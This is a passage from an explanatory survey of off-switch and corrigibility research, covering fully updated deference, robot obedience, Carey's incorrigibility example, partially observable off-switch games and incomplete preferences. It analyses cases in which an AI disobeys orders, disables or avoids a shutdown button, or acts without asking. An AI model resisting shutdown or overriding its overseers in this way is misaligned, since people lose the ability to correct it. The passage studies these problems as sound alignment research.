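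The game also assumes that waiting does not lower Ana's reward. Suppose instead that each interruption lowers it by 1 and that she never errs. If the robot is 60% sure that its action is good for her, it should still wait, because the expected reward is 5 for waiting and 2 for acting. If it is 95% sure, it should act, because the expected reward is 8.5 for waiting and 9 for acting.

### Deference fades as the robot learns

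The more the robot learns about Ana, the less reason it has to wait for her. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* raises this as an objection to the whole approach. If an AI's reason to let us switch it off is that we know something about its goal that it doesn't, it may do even better by learning this from us first. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

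Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, Ana's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour people prefer but certain that it should make paperclips, so its uncertainty doesn't help people persuade it not to make them.

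One reply is that deference should fade if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose Ana errs 10% of the time, and the robot is 95% sure about the papers. If it is right 95% of the time, she gets 9 on average when it acts alone and 8.5 when it waits, so she is better off if it doesn't wait. If it is right only 60% of the time, she gets 2 on average when it acts alone and would get 5 if it waited. The robot can't tell these cases apart, because it calculates 9 and 8.5 in both. Ana needs the switch most when the robot is confident but wrong, and that confidence makes it less likely to wait for her.

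This reply therefore holds only if the robot's hypotheses include the true reward function and its model of Ana is good enough to find it. The theorems on misspecification show that even small errors in that model can prevent the robot from finding it.

Designers could instead keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that received a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. Making it trust the estimate less gave it more reason to wait, but it also earned less reward because it became worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

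### Orders the robot can't explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do something else. The robot infers the person's reward parameters, θ, from the orders so far. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model earns more reward on average than one that always obeys, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

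A robot with a wrong model may disobey good orders. Suppose Ana's cup is empty and she tells the robot to take the hall so that it won't wake the cat. If the robot's candidate reward functions count only steps and spills, the carpet scores higher under all of them, so the robot will never follow this order. In simulations with random rewards, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could get less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to get more reward than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

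Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers the reward. It can use the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. With a suitable limit on the size of θ, it will then follow the first order it receives if any reward function it considers makes that order the best choice. A robot that averages over its posterior may refuse the same order because of its prior. Assuming the wrong β doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's behaviour, since that only rescales its estimate of the reward.

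The robot can use this to check its own model. It obeys during a trial period and tests whether it could have explained each order on its own. If it often couldn't, it is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check raised the reward of robots that lacked features and didn't lower the reward of those that had them all.

### A mistake the robot never questions

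*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that no amount of uncertainty about θ can correct. An AI system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the system calculates the risky option's value as 2 or 54.

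The faulty system prefers the risky option whatever the value of θ. An order to shut down gives it information only about θ, so it has no reason to obey. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. The person can't make up for this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Carey then considers several ways to add a shutdown button:

| Design | Can the person expect a positive reward? |
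|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the button | No |
| The button always works | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| The button always works, but the system can avoid situations where the person can press it | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | No, because even a correct system shuts itself down |
| The same, with as much reward for shutting down as for carrying on | Yes, if avoiding the button has a small cost; no, if it has a small benefit |

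The person can get 0.9 by ordering the safe option and pressing the button if the system ignores the order. The last design uses *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It fails if, for example, the system can gain a little by using the button's parts for something else.

Milli and colleagues' trial period doesn't protect against every error either. Suppose a robot's software records "stop" and "slow down" as the same action, and the robot always slows down when it chooses that action itself. It will predict Ana's orders perfectly during the trial, then keep moving when she tells it to stop.

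Carey concludes that obedience to the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. A small, separate module, simple enough for engineers to verify, should be able to override the system. Even if the system's reward function or prior is wrong, it should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

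### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that Ana knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an assistant may have a reason to act without asking even if it has the right goal and the person always reasons perfectly.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

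| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She still agrees only if she has version 2.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. This is the best possible pair of policies. When the assistant asks, she now also learns which version the assistant's code is for.

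Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's. If the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. But giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less.

In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

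| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. She refuses if it starts with 1 and agrees if it starts with 2, and the assistant does best to ask every time, for an average of 1. If she can see the full version number, she can refuse with version 1.0 and agree with 1.1. This is right for type B but wrong for type A, where it gives up the +1 and accepts the −2. So although she has more information, the assistant should ask her half as often, only about type B, and run type A without asking. This raises the average to 4/3.

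Making the assistant less informed can have a similar effect. In another example, it offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices but can do more harm than good for experts. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few. Fixing "some or many" bugs is worthwhile on average even for experts, although an expert would always refuse if the assistant always asked.

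An assistant that could tell the person everything it had observed could always defer without loss. But an assistant that can communicate only a little may defer less than one that can't communicate at all. In one game, the assistant always defers if it can't send messages. If it can choose between two messages, it acts alone almost all the time. With three messages it can describe everything it sees, so it can once more defer every time.

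By definition, the best policy pairs earn the person the most reward. Garber and colleagues still see reason to worry when these pairs involve less deference, because the reward function in the model may not capture everything she cares about, and she may then want the chance to object. They don't know how often such games arise in practice, and they assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty.

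### When the person can't compare the options

People may also appear to make mistakes because we force them to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who values two things and has no fixed way to trade them off. Her preferences are *incomplete*, because for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

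Suppose the robot offers to vacuum while Ana works, which is worth +10 to her for cleanliness and −8 for quiet. When she has to say yes or no, the weight she gives cleanliness varies from day to day, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and quiet gets the remaining weight. Vacuuming is then worth +1 to her on average, and she agrees on about 71% of days. A robot that assumes a fixed reward of +1 will treat her refusals on the other 29% as mistakes. It calculates an expected value of 0.71 for asking and 1 for vacuuming, so it vacuums without asking.

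Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of the reward never defers to a person who seems to make mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of the reward, but sometimes did when it kept a probability distribution over possible rewards.

Their remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn a separate reward for each thing a person values. If the person is rational, no other choice is then better than deferring, even when the robot is certain of her rewards. This guarantee is weaker than in the original game, because deferring and acting may be incomparable. Vacuuming gives Ana more cleanliness and less quiet than leaving the floor alone, so the two rewards don't determine what the robot should do.

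Benavoli and colleagues handle shutdown commands separately, by giving obedience *lexical priority*. This means that the robot first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers its tasks only to break ties. They don't use a bonus for obeying because enough unfinished tasks would eventually outweigh a finite one, and an infinite one would leave the robot unable to compare one task with another. "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to rewards like these, where no amount of one thing can make up for another.

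Such a rule would be hard to apply to a command like "never kill anyone", since even driving to fetch coffee carries a tiny risk of killing someone. A shutdown command is clearer, if stopping is safe. But in their model the command has already reached the robot when it chooses what to do, so the model doesn't rule out Carey's problem of a system that avoids the button. For example, a robot could stay out of earshot so that Ana can't tell it to stop.
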